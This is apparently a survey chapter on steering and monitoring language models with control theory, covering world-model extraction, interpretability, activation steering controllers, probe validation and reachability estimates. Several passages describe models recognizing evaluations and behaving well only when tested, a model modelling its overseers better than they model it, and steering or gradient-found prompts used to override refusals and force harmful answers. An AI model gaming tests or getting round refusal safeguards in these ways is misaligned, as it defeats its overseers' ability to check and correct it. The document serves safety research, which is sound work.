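"World model" is a loose term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define it precisely as an estimate of the probability that an action in one state of the environment leads to another given state.

Their agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent can then estimate every P with an error of at most

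√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Their algorithm gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and records which one it chooses. For example, suppose a button opens a door with unknown probability, and the agent must press it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent chooses whether to succeed by having the door open at most 60 times or more than 60 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely result. If its choice switches when the threshold is raised to about 70, the probability is about 0.7, even though the agent never stated a number.

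For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. For P = 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P. Richens and colleagues accept that a competent agent need not have learned about rare transitions. These transitions may matter most for safety. They also prove that an agent with goals only for the next step needs no model, since its choices can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

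They tested a simplified algorithm on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem requires the agent to see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents.

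If the theorem applied when the environment is another AI and the agent is a controller steering it, a controller that could bring a language model to many different multi-step goals would encode how the model responds to its inputs. The controller would identify the language model only in the sense of predicting its responses. The algorithm extracts an unlabeled table of probabilities from the controller's choices, and Richens and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that the agent uses the extracted model. The developer already has a better predictive model in the language model's weights.

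The theorem doesn't strictly apply either, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A language model's text only gets longer, so it can't return to an earlier state. A safety controller also usually has one goal, such as keeping a caution score at its target, and the integrator can do that without information about g.

The result may matter more in the opposite direction, when applied to the AI system's model of its controllers. A capable language model is an agent with many goals, and its environment includes the people and programs that monitor it. If it can complete long tasks whose success depends on how they react, then it encodes how they react. It may therefore have a better model of its controllers than they have of it. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers might extract an agent's model to check its plans, since the model becomes more accurate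 as the agent becomes more capable. So far they have extracted such models only in the 20-state environment.

### Good test results for different reasons

None of these theorems shows that someone who controls a language model must understand its activations. The argument specific to AI comes closer.

Two models can refuse every dangerous request in a test for different reasons, one because the request is dangerous and the other because it has recognized the test. If the second model recognizes 95 percent of tests, always behaves well when it does, and otherwise misbehaves 5 percent of the time, it has a 0.25 percent chance of failing any single test and about a 47 percent chance of passing 300 in a row. Those 300 passes would suggest a failure rate below 1 percent, but the rate in real use would be 5 percent. Running more tests would help only slowly, and disguising them better would help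 only until the model learned to recognize those too.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei makes this point about deceit, which is behavior designed to mislead. He compares testing for it from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants interpretability to serve as a test set, the data that researchers withhold from training so they can check the result independently. Developers should therefore hesitate to train a model on what their interpretability tools report, since the model could learn to produce good readings.

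Amodei extended the argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that looking inside a model lets a developer, in principle, deduce what it would do in situations she can't test. A watch may tick normally a month before it breaks down, but someone who opens it can see the worn part. He also had evidence by then. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had recognized some of its pre-release tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model internally so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated, its behavior got worse.

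In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* said that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, how carefully they train it, and whether they are willing to hold models back.

The experiment with the altered model is the best evidence for this view, because the model's good test behavior depended on an internal condition that would be absent in ordinary use. The experiment doesn't show that only interpretability could have revealed this dependence. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning, which would target the same condition without examining the internals, but this works only if the model reasons about tests in writing.

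The watch analogy also assumes too much. A watchmaker can predict how a worn gear will behave next month because she knows how metal behaves. Researchers who label part of a network "suspects a test" have no comparable theory for predicting whether the label will hold beyond the finite set of prompts they checked. They are still extrapolating, but from a mechanism instead of from behavior, which is an improvement if the same mechanism operates in the new situation. They need evidence for that as well.

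### One direction for monitoring, prediction and suppression

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is the best practical example of what partial knowledge of the internals can do. From a trait's name and a short description, its pipeline generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, then takes the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The result is a steering vector with a label that people chose in advance. The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

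Adding a vector to the activations produced its trait, which is evidence of cause and effect. The researchers also wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations pointed along the vector before the model began its answer. This measurement predicted whether the answer would show the trait.

Next they trained the models on data that induced bad traits. Training on a dataset of only wrong answers to math problems made a model more evil and sycophantic, and it hallucinated more. Subtracting the vector after training suppressed the trait but made the model less capable in general. Adding the vector during training worked better. Suppose the data would push a model 4 units toward "evil". If the developers add those 4 units during training, changing the weights in that direction does little to improve the model's fit to the data,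 so the model is close to where it began once they stop adding the vector. With this method, scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell little or not at all.

The vectors also predicted the effect of training data before training began. The researchers scored samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, by how much each should strengthen a trait. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and those trained on low-scoring samples typically showed less. The pattern persisted after another language model removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Measuring the internals therefore detected an influence that a model reading the text had missed, a result that proponents of the behavioral view cannot easily answer.

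The experiments are very different from the case that worries Amodei, because neither model was trying to hide anything and the researchers chose the traits beforehand. The method therefore offers no protection against a trait that nobody thought to name. The experiments also don't establish that only these vectors would have passed the tests. Preventive steering conflicts with Amodei's rule about test sets, because a developer who uses the same vector to shape training and then to check the result no longer has an independent measurement.

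### How much understanding the view asks for

Amodei, the main advocate of this view, doesn't ask for a full understanding of a model. This is his answer to critics who object that the view makes control impossible, since nobody fully understands a language model. He writes that progress in interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter". He wants a check-up, something like a brain scan, that is very likely to find problems such as a tendency to deceive, a drive for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei reports that in one exercise several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and that some of them did so with the help of interpretability tools.

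In control engineering, the concept of detectability lets an engineer leave part of a system's state unmeasured. By analogy, a developer could ignore most of what a model computes if she could monitor the few internal quantities that lead to harm, such as whether the model represents the current conversation as a test.

But an engineer who relies on detectability has also shown that everything she doesn't measure dies out, and interpretability has no equivalent yet. By Amodei's own account, his company had by 2025 found over 30 million features, patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3 percent at most. Finding a feature that reveals deception would be important, but a developer who finds none still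 knows little about the rest of the model.

To close that gap, she would need a limit on what the unexamined part can do, but setting one does not necessarily require knowing what that part represents. Bhargava and colleagues needed the exact weights of a single attention head to compute their bound for it, but they did not need to know what any of the numbers represent.

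## The view that a numerical model suffices without interpretation

An engineer can model a chemical reactor by fitting coefficients that predict its response, without assigning a physical meaning to each one. Researchers can steer language models in the same way, using weights, activations and Jacobians. They have to choose a behavior and find a direction in activation space that tracks it, but they can leave almost everything else in the network unlabeled. Whether this is enough for safety depends on what the resulting guarantees cover.

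### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, train a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. The probe multiplies the activation h by a vector w and converts the result to a probability, so a limit p on the probability amounts to a limit c on w·h. When w·h exceeds c, the controller adds

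(c − w·h) w / |w|²

to the activation. Otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and c = 5. The score w·h is 10, which is 5 too high, and |w|² is 25. The change is therefore −5/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), and the new activation, (1.4, 0.2), has a score of 5. This change has length 1, and no shorter one would work, because movement at right angles to w adds length without affecting the score. Reaching the same score by lowering only the first component would take a change of −1.67.

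To find the smallest changes for the whole network at once, the controller would have to account for how a change at one layer affects all later ones. Cheng and colleagues found no way to do this quickly or with a guaranteed optimum, so they treat each layer as a black box and find the smallest change for it separately. After these changes, every probe's output is at most p by construction.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 30,000 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The probes classified 86 to 90 percent of held-out comments correctly. The models then continued sentence openings from the web, and a separate classifier judged the results. The researchers focused on the continuations that were toxic without steering, 25 for Llama and 37 for each of the others. Fewer of these remained toxic as they lowered p. At p = 0.01, Llama did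 about as well as the version its maker had trained to follow instructions.

But the limit on the probe did not reliably limit toxicity. With accurate probes, the share of toxic continuations should have stayed below p, but it did so only for Mistral. The probe's scores correlated with the separate classifier's at 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pythia's probes had been the most accurate on the held-out comments, so high accuracy on other people's comments did not show that a probe would track toxicity in the model's own writing.

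### Feedback from layer to layer

PID control adds a derivative term, based on how fast the error is changing, to the proportional and integral terms described earlier. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply it by treating the layers of a network as time steps. Their error r(k) is the ordinary steering vector at layer k, the gap between the mean activations for the wanted and the unwanted behavior. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this gap, so they classify it as proportional control. Their own steering vector is

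u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd [r(k) − r(k−1)]

For example, suppose the gap along some direction is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 at three successive layers, with Kp = 0.5 and Ki = Kd = 0.1. At the third layer, the proportional term is 0.25, the integral term is 0.16 and the derivative term is −0.01, so the controller adds 0.40. Steering at one layer changes the gap at the next, so in the version for reducing toxicity, the researchers compute the vectors in order from first layer to last.

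The stability claim concerns the average error e, which follows

e(k+1) = A(k)[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

where A(k) is the average Jacobian of the layer and w(k) collects whatever the average leaves out. Let M be a number that the norm of A(k), the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, never exceeds. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loop with proportional and integral terms is input-to-state stable if M|1 − Kp| + M·Ki is below 1. With M = 2 and Kp = 0.7, any Ki below 0.2 satisfies this. With M = 4 and the same Kp, the first term alone is 1.2, and the theorem does not apply for any Ki. When the condition holds, the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reproduce through A(k), and the rest remains. They also prove that a small enough derivative term preserves stability, and that it does not make the first overshoot larger.

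The assumption fails if even one layer amplifies too much. The theorem also describes an average over prompts, but steering works far better on some prompts than on others. Even a stable loop needs time to settle, and Gemma2-2B, one of the tested models, has 26 layers. The illustrations of the theory use a trained network and a randomly initialized one with 150 layers.

On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the controller reduced the toxic share about eightfold, from 4.17 to 0.51 percent on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 0.72 percent on Llama3-8B. The best alternative reached 0.68 and 1.21 percent. Scores on MMLU fell by less than two points. When a language model judged the same kind of output, the reduction was only 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama, so the measured improvement depended heavily on how toxicity was scored. The controller was also tested on making models comply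 with harmful requests. It succeeded on 92.7 percent of the test prompts for Qwen2.5-14B, against 90.4 percent for ordinary steering vectors.

### A linear model of every layer

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that PID steering is in effect open-loop, because its vectors come from averages the developer computes in advance. Their alternative adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from the 1960s, and responds to each activation as the model runs.

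They begin with a linear model of each layer. If x(k) is the deviation of the activation from a reference, then

x(k+1) ≈ A(k)x(k) + u(k)

where A(k) is the layer's Jacobian at the mean activation for the wanted behavior. The controller should keep both the deviations and its own interventions small, so it minimizes the sum over layers of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The developer chooses Q and R. A larger R makes the steering gentler.

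The solution is a rule u(k) = −K(k)x(k). To find the gains K(k), the developer starts at the last layer, sets S = Q there, and works backward:

K(k) = (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹ S(k+1) A(k)

S(k) = Q + Aᵀ(k) S(k+1) [A(k) − K(k)]

S(k) measures the total penalty that a deviation at layer k will add over the remaining layers. In a one-dimensional example where every layer amplifies deviations by a factor of 1.2 and Q = R = 1, the last gain is 1.2/2 = 0.6, which gives S = 1 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.72 one layer earlier. The gain before that is 0.76, and the one before that is 0.79. Early gains are higher because an uncorrected early error adds to the penalty at every later layer. With these gains, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.11 over the three layers, whereas without control it would grow to 1.73.

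At each layer, v is the ordinary steering vector toward the wanted behavior, scaled to length 1. The target, or setpoint, is the vector's original length times a chosen factor λ. The controller subtracts v·h, the component of the activation h along v, from the setpoint, multiplies the difference by Kv, and adds the result to h. It therefore measures the activation along v but changes it along Kv. The Jacobians determine the direction of Kv, which generally differs from that of v.

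Recomputing Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them. To justify this, they compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B on a scale where 1 means the dominant directions coincide. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was only about 0.5 even for prompts on the same topic.

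The tracking bound adds up three sources of error. The starting deviation from the reference shrinks or grows according to the factors A − K. Each layer then adds a mismatch, because the network would not follow the path of averaged activations on its own, and a curvature term proportional to the square of the deviation. If each layer halves deviations, the mismatch is 0.05 and the curvature term is 0.1d², then a deviation d becomes at most 0.5d + 0.05 + 0.1d² at the next layer. When the deviation starts at 1, the bound falls to 0.65, 0.42 and 0.28, and settles near 0.1. When it starts at 6, the bound rises to 6.65 and keeps growing. The guarantee is therefore useful only for activations that begin reasonably close to the reference.

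In ten trial runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual error stayed within the bound at every layer. But the bound uses the largest curvature observed in a sample, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt outside that sample.

Their toxicity tests used five runs of 1,000 prompts. They built Setpoint PID as a baseline. It is a PID controller that follows the same setpoint online.

| Toxic continuations (%) | Unsteered | PID steering of Nguyen and colleagues | Setpoint PID | Linear quadratic |
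|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

A rate of 0.12 percent is six toxic texts in 5,000. It is striking that the earlier PID method failed on Qwen, since its theory was supposed to apply across architectures.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, linear quadratic steering raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85 on Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 83 to 75 percent, a considerable drop for a method meant to intervene as little as possible.

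### Scoring neurons from Jacobians

Jacobians can also indicate which parts of a network an input can reach and which parts affect the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) does this with two matrices from control theory. The controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction affects the output. Near a particular input, let B be the Jacobian from the input to all hidden neurons and C the Jacobian from those neurons to the output. Moon defines the Gramians as BBᵀ and CᵀC, and each neuron's two scores are its diagonal entries in these matrices. The eigenvectors of their product give the directions that carry most of the signal from input to output, and a neuron's overall importance depends on its share in those directions.

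One of Moon's examples has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the controllability scores of the four neurons are 0.55, 0.06, 0.22 and 0.01. The observability scores are 0, 0, 0.47 and 0.19, because C contains only direct effects on the output, and neurons in the first hidden layer have none. But the first neuron does affect the output through the second layer. With Moon's weights, raising it by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.027, so its score of zero does not mean that it is harmless. Since there is only one input, the overall importance ranking is also just the ranking by controllability, which does not take the output into account.

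The scores hold only near the chosen input, and Moon shows that they shift when neurons saturate. The method also leaves out time, so it can't detect a slowly growing component like the one in the hidden-growth plant. Moon applied it only to two toy networks, the larger with six hidden neurons.

### Directions that read and directions that write

All three controllers regulate a number that the developer computes from activations. A direction that predicts a concept may not produce it, so regulating the number may not change the text. Suppose an activation has two components. One copies the concept exactly, but no later layer uses it. The other copies it with some noise and determines what the model writes. A probe will rely on the exact copy, and a controller that changes only that component can move the probe's output to any value without changing the text.

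Probes and steering vectors also behave differently under a change of coordinates. If a developer rewrites the activations as h = Tz, a steering vector v becomes T⁻¹v, but a probe w becomes Tᵀw. In the worked example for Cheng's method, suppose she records the first component in units ten times smaller. The smallest change that satisfies the probe is then about (−0.01, −1.24) in the old units, instead of (−0.6, −0.8). Both changes bring the score to exactly 5, and the guarantee doesn't indicate which one makes the text less toxic. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes the same asymmetry for linear maps between two models, where the map itself carries steering directions across but probes need the transpose of the reverse map.

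*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in practice by testing every method on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and making the model write about it (steering). The tests covered 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, and the ratings were combined so that a zero on any one gives zero overall.

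Some of the methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
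| Autoencoder feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe came within 0.002 of the best detection score but was among the worst methods at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. ReFT-r1 shows that one vector can do both reasonably well when researchers train it for both, although it still fell well short of prompting the model.

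*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of the autoencoders' poor result using two scores for each feature. Both scores are based on the tokens that the feature's direction would promote if it acted directly on the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are among those tokens. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes such tokens more likely. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has a low input score and a high output score, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were common in the first half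 of the network and high output scores in the last third.

When they kept only features with high output scores, steering scores on the AxBench concepts rose to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 at another. Their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the scores by about 90 percent at the first layer and 20 percent at the second. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the figures Wu and colleagues had published.

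Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a weaker separation between detecting a concept and steering with it. They labeled autoencoder features by matching them to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. To their surprise, dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. Detection may therefore predict steering fairly well for the most clearly detectable topics, even if not for concepts in general.

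The other 2026 studies mostly support the separation between probing and steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions at equal side effects and found that the best probe was never the best steering direction in six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness and sentiment, a sweep across layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a model's choice between conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases reached a steering score of only 0.156, but an average of several probes reached 0.530, so vectors made from probes can sometimes steer well. For medical errors, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on that case. About 88 percent of the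 signal overlapped with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

Skifstad and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to override refusals. On Gemma-2-9B, their controller reduced refusals of 104 harmful requests from 100 percent to zero, but the model gave a harmful answer to only 14 percent of them. Steering at every token, rather than only the last, raised that figure to 77 percent. This matters to a developer who wants the opposite result, because a behavior she thinks of as one thing may depend on several directions, and holding one of them at a setpoint does not control the others.

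A direction that detects a concept may not steer it well, but an engineer can address this problem numerically, without interpreting the network. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first finds the directions with the most capacity to affect later computation, then trains a probe only within them. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, and steering improved substantially. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how cleanly a concept separates in the model's output space, and this measure correlated with the strength of the steering effect at 0.86 to 0.90. The difference between detection and steering is therefore a strong objection to controllers that act on whatever a probe detects, but a weaker one to the engineering position as a whole, because engineers can measure effects on the output as well as correlations with a label.

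### What it costs to validate a probe

Defenders of this view can also reply that a developer may check a probe against behavior and then rely on it, but the check has to use text that the model wrote while being steered. Once Cheng's controller has acted, every activation that was over the limit scores exactly c, so the probe no longer distinguishes the texts that became harmless from those that are still toxic. A strong correlation between probe scores and behavior in unsteered text is therefore no evidence that the probe works on steered text.

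The check that needs the least compute is the output score of Arad and colleagues, which takes one run of the model per feature. But it uses a single neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measures only whether certain words become more likely. That may be adequate for "hair", but not for deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

Judging whole answers takes much more work. For each steering method and layer, AxBench generates answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths for 500 concepts, or 70,000 texts, and a language model rates each one three times. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 texts for every pair of feature and label. They also found that the judge had given a concept score of zero to some texts that were clearly about the target topic, so the judge needs checking too.

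A developer needs about 3,000 clean trials as evidence for a failure rate below 0.1 percent, by the same reasoning that made 300 evidence for a rate below 1 percent. She has to repeat the trials whenever she changes the model, the layer or the steering strength.

Validation also requires someone to recognize the harm in the finished text. For toxicity, people can read a sample and correct the classifier. But if reviewers miss a backdoor in a long program, they will count that program as a success, and the probe will appear more reliable than it is.

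## Whether the desired behavior can be reached from every starting point

A controller can bring about only the outputs that its inputs can produce. Safety requires that the operator have inputs that lead to safe behavior from every conversation the model might be in, and that no input from anyone else lead to harmful behavior from any of them. These requirements conflict because a highly controllable model is easier for both operators and attackers to steer.

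### What short prompts can force

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of four to ten tokens that would force a chosen next token in a passage. They used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Other researchers had already used it to write jailbreaks.

Their 97 percent success rate is for the token that actually came next in the passage, which is a fairly easy target. They reached the 75 tokens the model ranked highest at least 85 percent of the time. For targets spread evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the rate for Falcon-7b was 46 percent. Among the targets they did reach, rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be, and a prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These results cover single tokens, not harmful paragraphs, but they show that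 a developer can't rule out an output just because the model gives it a tiny probability in ordinary use.

The upper bound that Bhargava and colleagues prove for a single attention head is based on what the prompt would have to cancel. Without a prompt, the fixed text produces an output vector for each of its tokens. Part of that vector points along the desired output, and the rest is at right angles to it. A prompt of k tokens can cancel a right-angle part of length at most kγ, where

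γ = e^α σM / g

Here M is the greatest length of any prompt token's vector, σ is the most the head's value matrix can stretch a vector, e^α limits the attention one prompt token can attract, and g is the total attention the fixed tokens attract.

If σM = 1, g = 20 and α = 1, then γ is about 0.14. When the right-angle part has length 0.5, no prompt of three tokens can reach the desired output, because three tokens cancel at most 0.41. With four tokens the limit is 0.54, so the theorem no longer rules out this output. The bound also weakens quickly as α grows. With α = 5, γ is 7.4, so the limit for even one prompt token is 7.4. If no token's vector is longer than M, this head's outputs never have a length above 1, so the bound is useless even for a one-token prompt.

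For whole networks, theory suggests greater reachability. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard building blocks, as well as GPT-style transformers, are almost always surjective, meaning that for every possible output, some input produces it. There are far more possible output vectors than prompts, so the inputs in this theorem can't all be text. An attacker who can only type prompts may therefore be unable to produce every output, but someone who can feed arbitrary numbers into the network doesn't have that limit.

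### Estimating reachable sets from samples

*GenCtrl* replaces the search with random sampling, which allows statistical guarantees. It treats a dialogue as a black-box control system, so its calculations use no information about the model's weights or activations. The state is the text so far, the input is the user's message at each turn, and a fixed function turns the model's reply into a measurement, such as its character count or a formality score between 0 and 1.

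Because prompts consist of discrete tokens, a model can produce only a countable set of scores, and an estimate given as a continuous interval could include many scores that never occur. The toolkit therefore divides the scale into N bins (ten for formality, with a tolerance of 0.1) and ignores any bin that the sampled inputs produce with a probability below a chosen threshold p.

The theorem for a single starting state follows in a few lines. If a bin has probability p or more, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the developer needs

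m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N samples in any case.

Controllability requires reaching the same bins from different starting states. The toolkit draws k starting states at random, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. If fewer than a share 1 − α of starting states can reach a bin, it survives this test with a probability of at most (1 − α)^k. *GenCtrl* proves that with

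k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α)

the bins kept by mistake have a total weight below ε with confidence 1 − δ′, provided that all k reachable sets are accurate. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the thresholds and the overall confidence, and let the program find the m and k that need the fewest samples in total.
2. Draw a starting state.
3. Run m dialogues from it with random inputs, and record which bins the replies fall into.
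4. Repeat for all k starting states, and keep the bins that every one of them reached.

The researchers set α to 0.1 and the other thresholds to 0.05. For formality, the combination requiring the fewest dialogues was 61 starting states with 204 samples each, or 12,444 dialogues. The choice of starting states accounts for roughly 0.03 of the permitted 0.05 chance of error, and the rest is divided among the 61 reachable sets.

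The procedure is stricter than its guarantee may suggest. A bin that can be reached from 95 percent of starting states has only a 4 percent chance of being reachable from all 61 sampled states. A low result therefore doesn't show that most conversations can't be controlled.

### Asking for a given level of formality

The starting states in the formality experiment were conversation openings written by another language model. The user then asked for a story with a specific level of formality, such as 25.65 percent, and a neural network scored the reply. If the score missed the target, the user told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. This continued for up to five turns.

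Without examples in the request, none of the three models was fully controllable, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range after five turns, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57 percent of it. Other tasks gave quite different rankings, also with five examples and five turns:

| Share of the range covered | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
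| Formality from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Odd or even integer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Gemma3-4B can reach any level of formality from nearly any starting point, but it can't reliably write both odd and even numbers. Nobody could have predicted either result from the other.

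Feedback often made the models overshoot. When Qwen3-4B had to write at 96.31 percent formality, its first reply scored 99.72. After being told this, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64. Although the feedback gave complete information about the error, the model then changed a word or two at each turn, never got below 99.62, and on the fifth turn returned to the sentence from the second.

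Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage kept rising with size when the request contained no examples. But even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a program that ignored the request and scored at random. All these models are small by current standards, so the trend is a better guide to today's systems than the individual scores are.

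Coverage is also a weaker measure than obedience, because a value counts as reachable if any sampled input produces it, whether or not the user asked for that value. When the models picked tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, all three reached full coverage on odd and even numbers but followed the request less faithfully. Two image generators produced the whole range of color saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. An operator of such a system knows that some input produces the desired output, but not which one.

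The set that *GenCtrl* reports is the wrong one for checking harmful outputs, because it is an intersection and would leave out dangerous text that is reachable from only one of 61 starting states. A safety check has to use the union, which includes everything that occurred from any starting state. Developers can compute the union from the sampled dialogues, all of which the toolkit returns.

### How many samples rare outcomes need

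For complicated measurements, the researchers suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe. With N = 2 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives these sample sizes for one starting state:

| Smallest probability the samples must cover | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.7 million |

The figure of 368 is slightly higher than the 300 clean trials that rule out a 1 percent failure rate, because the theorem covers both bins at once. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests would still produce about a thousand unsafe replies. To expect fewer than one, its developer would need about 3.7 billion clean samples, which is more than the number of requests the service answers.

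Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer an alternative that needs fewer queries. They estimate the probability that each query leads to the behavior, rather than recording only whether it did, so a query with a probability of 0.001 provides information even if the behavior doesn't occur. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. A few thousand queries might therefore be enough where a few million would otherwise be needed. But the forecast assumes that the trend continues, and it would fail if the model had a trigger that none of the tested queries came close to.

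Collecting examples of rare failures also takes a lot of compute. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for drawing realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behavior. No earlier training method beat the baseline, which is to sample until there are enough examples and then fine-tune the model on them. If the behavior occurs once in a million transcripts, the baseline needs a million transcripts on average for each example.

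*GenCtrl*'s guarantees do not transfer to a new input distribution, new starting states or a new scorer. Attackers choose their own inputs, and the results of Bhargava and colleagues show how much this matters. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so there are about 18 quintillion prompts of four tokens. If exactly one of them forces a harmful output, random sampling will almost never find that prompt and the output will correctly count as negligible under the theorem, but a gradient search may find the prompt in an afternoon.

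### Prompts on which steering works backwards

The same question applies when an operator's inputs are changes to activations. *GenCtrl*'s theorems cover activation steering too, but its experiments use prompts. Other researchers have measured how steering changes a model's behavior on individual prompts, which is directly relevant to g, the change in a behavior's score per unit of steering strength.

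Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how strongly a steering vector affects a model's answer to each prompt. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or its attitude to risks from AI. For each question, they added the steering vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and recorded the lead of the answer that shows the behavior, measured in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities. They then fitted a straight line to these points and called its slope the question's "steerability". For example, if the lead is −1.0 at strength −1, 0.2 without steering and 1.4 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.2.

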